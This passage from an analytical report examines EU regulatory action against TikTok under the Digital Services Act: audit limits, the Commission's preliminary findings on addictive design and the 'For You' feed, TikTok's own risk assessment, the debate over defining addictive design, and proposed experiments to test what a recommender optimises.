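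Solarova and colleagues trace these weaknesses to methods designed for accounts and office software. Auditors inspect documents, watch procedures, interview staff, ask third parties for confirmation and repeat some steps themselves. These methods suit a rule that two managers must approve any payment above €10,000, because a rule that works today will probably work tomorrow. But a ranking model that retrains on new data may respond differently to the same button next month.

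They also observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted that its evidence was limited, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. If this held generally, platforms would benefit from hiring auditors who look less closely. But the pattern comes from one KPMG report and three from EY, so it may reflect a difference between the firms. The researchers also saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential parts may describe stronger tests.

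They propose adding test accounts to the official audits. An auditor could have both legal access to documents and control over the accounts, a combination independent researchers usually lack. The study didn't examine how auditors reviewed the operators' assessments of risks to wellbeing, which became the main issue in the Commission's case against TikTok.

### Endless scrolling on TikTok

The Commission can itself investigate a platform instead of relying on auditors the operator pays. It opened its case against TikTok in 2024 and has since split it into several parts.

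| Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| December 2025 | Transparency of advertising | Closed after TikTok made binding commitments |
| February 2026 | Addictive design | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| July 2026 | Protection of minors | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| November 2026 | The "rabbit hole effect" of the recommender | Preliminary finding of a breach |

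The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) sets out the February allegation that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender constantly reward users with new videos and put them on "autopilot", which may lead to compulsive use. The Commission also alleges that TikTok failed to assess the risk adequately and ignored warning signs, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it.

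The Commission also considers TikTok's safeguards ineffective. Users can easily dismiss its screen-time reminders, and parents need time and skill to set up its parental controls. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender.

Its evidence includes TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, the company's answers to questions, a review of published research and interviews with experts. Outsiders could not have obtained the internal data. If that data showed, for example, that half of a group of fifteen-year-olds were watching after midnight on school nights, it would be better evidence of harm than total viewing time. But it wouldn't show that infinite scroll was the cause, because some of them might stay up just as late playing a video game.

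TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

### Rabbit holes and the "not interested" button

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission addressed the ranking itself in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, which describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission says this repetition can harm users' mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.

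*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports how investigators tested this. They analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and also obtained internal documents and data. An official said they had not needed the exact algorithm. The investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as ones about what somebody eats in a day. One such video is harmless to most people, but the officials were concerned about viewers who see hundreds of them.

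The allegation most directly about the coded objective concerns the "not interested" button. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's statement that TikTok's software ranks by users' viewing time "over their choice to see less of certain content". This is a claim about relative weights, like the claim that a reply is worth more than 7/3 likes.

In a hypothetical version of the ranking, a video's score is the number of seconds the user will probably watch, minus 10 points if she has pressed "not interested" on similar videos. If she has pressed it on diet videos, one that would hold her for 25 seconds scores 15, while a cooking video that would hold her for 12 seconds scores 12. The button lowers the diet video's score, but the video still comes first. An auditor who checked only whether the button had any influence would approve it, although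 the user would conclude, correctly for her purposes, that it doesn't work.

TikTok also uses what it calls dispersion to avoid showing similar videos one after another. The Commission says this doesn't reduce the repetition enough, and officials said refreshing the feed helps only briefly. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly.

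TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented how the platform works. It said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. The company can now examine the Commission's file and answer in writing. The Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services before it decides. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

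The public can't yet judge how strong the evidence is. The Commission's summary doesn't say how many real users end up in such a sequence or how long it lasts. Officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for the tests. The secrecy is sensible for a regulator that expects to test other platforms too, but it prevents independent researchers from repeating the work. TikTok's access to the file partly substitutes for independent replication, since the company has an incentive to look for mistakes.

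Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts this as the fifth preliminary finding in the case and says it has had no far-reaching consequences for TikTok so far. The Commission has also reached preliminary conclusions about other platforms, and in July 2026 it told Meta to remove "addictive" features from Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

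### How TikTok assessed its own risk

The case also shows what an operator can leave out of a risk assessment that looks complete. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) analyses the report that TikTok filed for 2025. In that report, TikTok recognises that repeated videos on one theme, which it calls "Concentrated Content", may harm people even if each video follows its rules.

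TikTok gives one set of ratings to "Online Engagement Risks", a broad category that includes repeated videos, extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the category's risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. A reader can't tell whether the improvement came from fewer repeated videos or from fewer dangerous challenges.

Another weakness in the evidence for the lower rating is that TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, whereas dispersion deals with videos that the rules allow. TikTok could therefore remove twice as many forbidden videos and still show a teenager fifty permitted ones in a row about losing weight. The report also doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates before dispersion takes effect.

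Isola adds that TikTok measures the tools it offers users by how many people adopt them. Adoption is only a proxy for effectiveness. Three million people may press a button because it works, or because the feed keeps showing them videos they don't want. A better measure would compare how many similar videos they see in the following week with how many are seen by people whose presses TikTok had temporarily ignored.

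### What makes a design addictive?

The February findings depend on a link between design features and compulsive use. *Addictive online design*, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published on 11 November 2026, reviews the evidence. It describes addictive design as aimed at captivating attention and maximising engagement. It covers the business model behind such design, common features and how they work psychologically, the problematic use that might result, the possible risks to wellbeing, and how well different policies work.

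The review treats problematic use and harm to wellbeing as possible results of such design, and covers gaps in the evidence and points of debate. This uncertainty is compatible with the Commission's case, because the DSA requires operators to assess risks before anyone has proved harm. Showing that infinite scroll had made a particular person ill would not be enough to make that case.

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) rejects the category altogether. It objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause it. It also argues that the Commission confuses addiction with engagement, and that by the same reasoning a gripping book or television series would be addictive.

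The comparison with books is a fair criticism of definitions that rely on engagement alone, but it has less force against definitions that rely on what users want. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, most people who could set time limits did so, and measuring this required no diagnosis. A similar experiment could test a single feature, such as autoplay, by giving users a permanent switch for it and counting how many turn the feature off and leave it off. If few did, autoplay would look more like the gripping book. This test would work less well for children, who may not foresee the harm, and for people who never find the switch.

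Lawmakers have gone ahead without settling the matter. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, report that "addictive design" appears for the first time in the operative parts of proposed EU laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. The Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let consumers disable features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. If operators also had to publish how people used these switches, the requirement could produce this kind of evidence.

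The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could make the restriction weak, because an operator might add children's survey answers to the ranking score but give them so little weight that the order of the videos hardly changed. To enforce the rule, a regulator would have to compare the feed with and without the added signal.

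### Testing the paperwork or the platform

Disclosures, risk reports and the first audits mainly show whether documents and controls exist. They can establish that an operator recognised a danger or offered users a control. TikTok did both, but the Commission still concluded that its feed kept repeating harmful themes.

The Commission's own investigation goes further because it examines what the feed does. If its conclusion about the "not interested" button is correct, the Commission has learned something about the coded objective without having the code. But observing a feed under one set of rules can't test the effective objective, because it can't show what the system restores when conditions change.

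The changes the Commission wants could provide that test. TikTok might remove viewing time from the ranking in a random half of the EU's regions. Suppose average use falls from 60 minutes a day to 50 in those regions and stays at 60 elsewhere. If use in those regions is back at 58 minutes three months later, something in the system has restored it.

Creators, managers or the software itself might have restored the lost ten minutes. The software could rank videos in nearly the same order using likes and repeat views, because people often like or rewatch the videos they watch longest. In each case, viewing time would be a strong candidate for the effective objective. If use instead stayed at 50 minutes, the extra ten minutes had depended on the removed signal.

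The investigators would also need to count how often vulnerable users still saw long runs of similar videos, and ask users whether the new feed suited them better. Otherwise the regulator might treat a change in viewing time as a measure of wellbeing, as the operators did.

Operators already run comparisons of this kind. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the report, the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. His death is a reason to require independent ethical review of such experiments, particularly when they withhold a protection from children. But comparing that group with everyone else could show whether the changes reduced repetition and how much they reduced viewing time, and a regulator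 could demand those results without exposing anyone to a new experiment.
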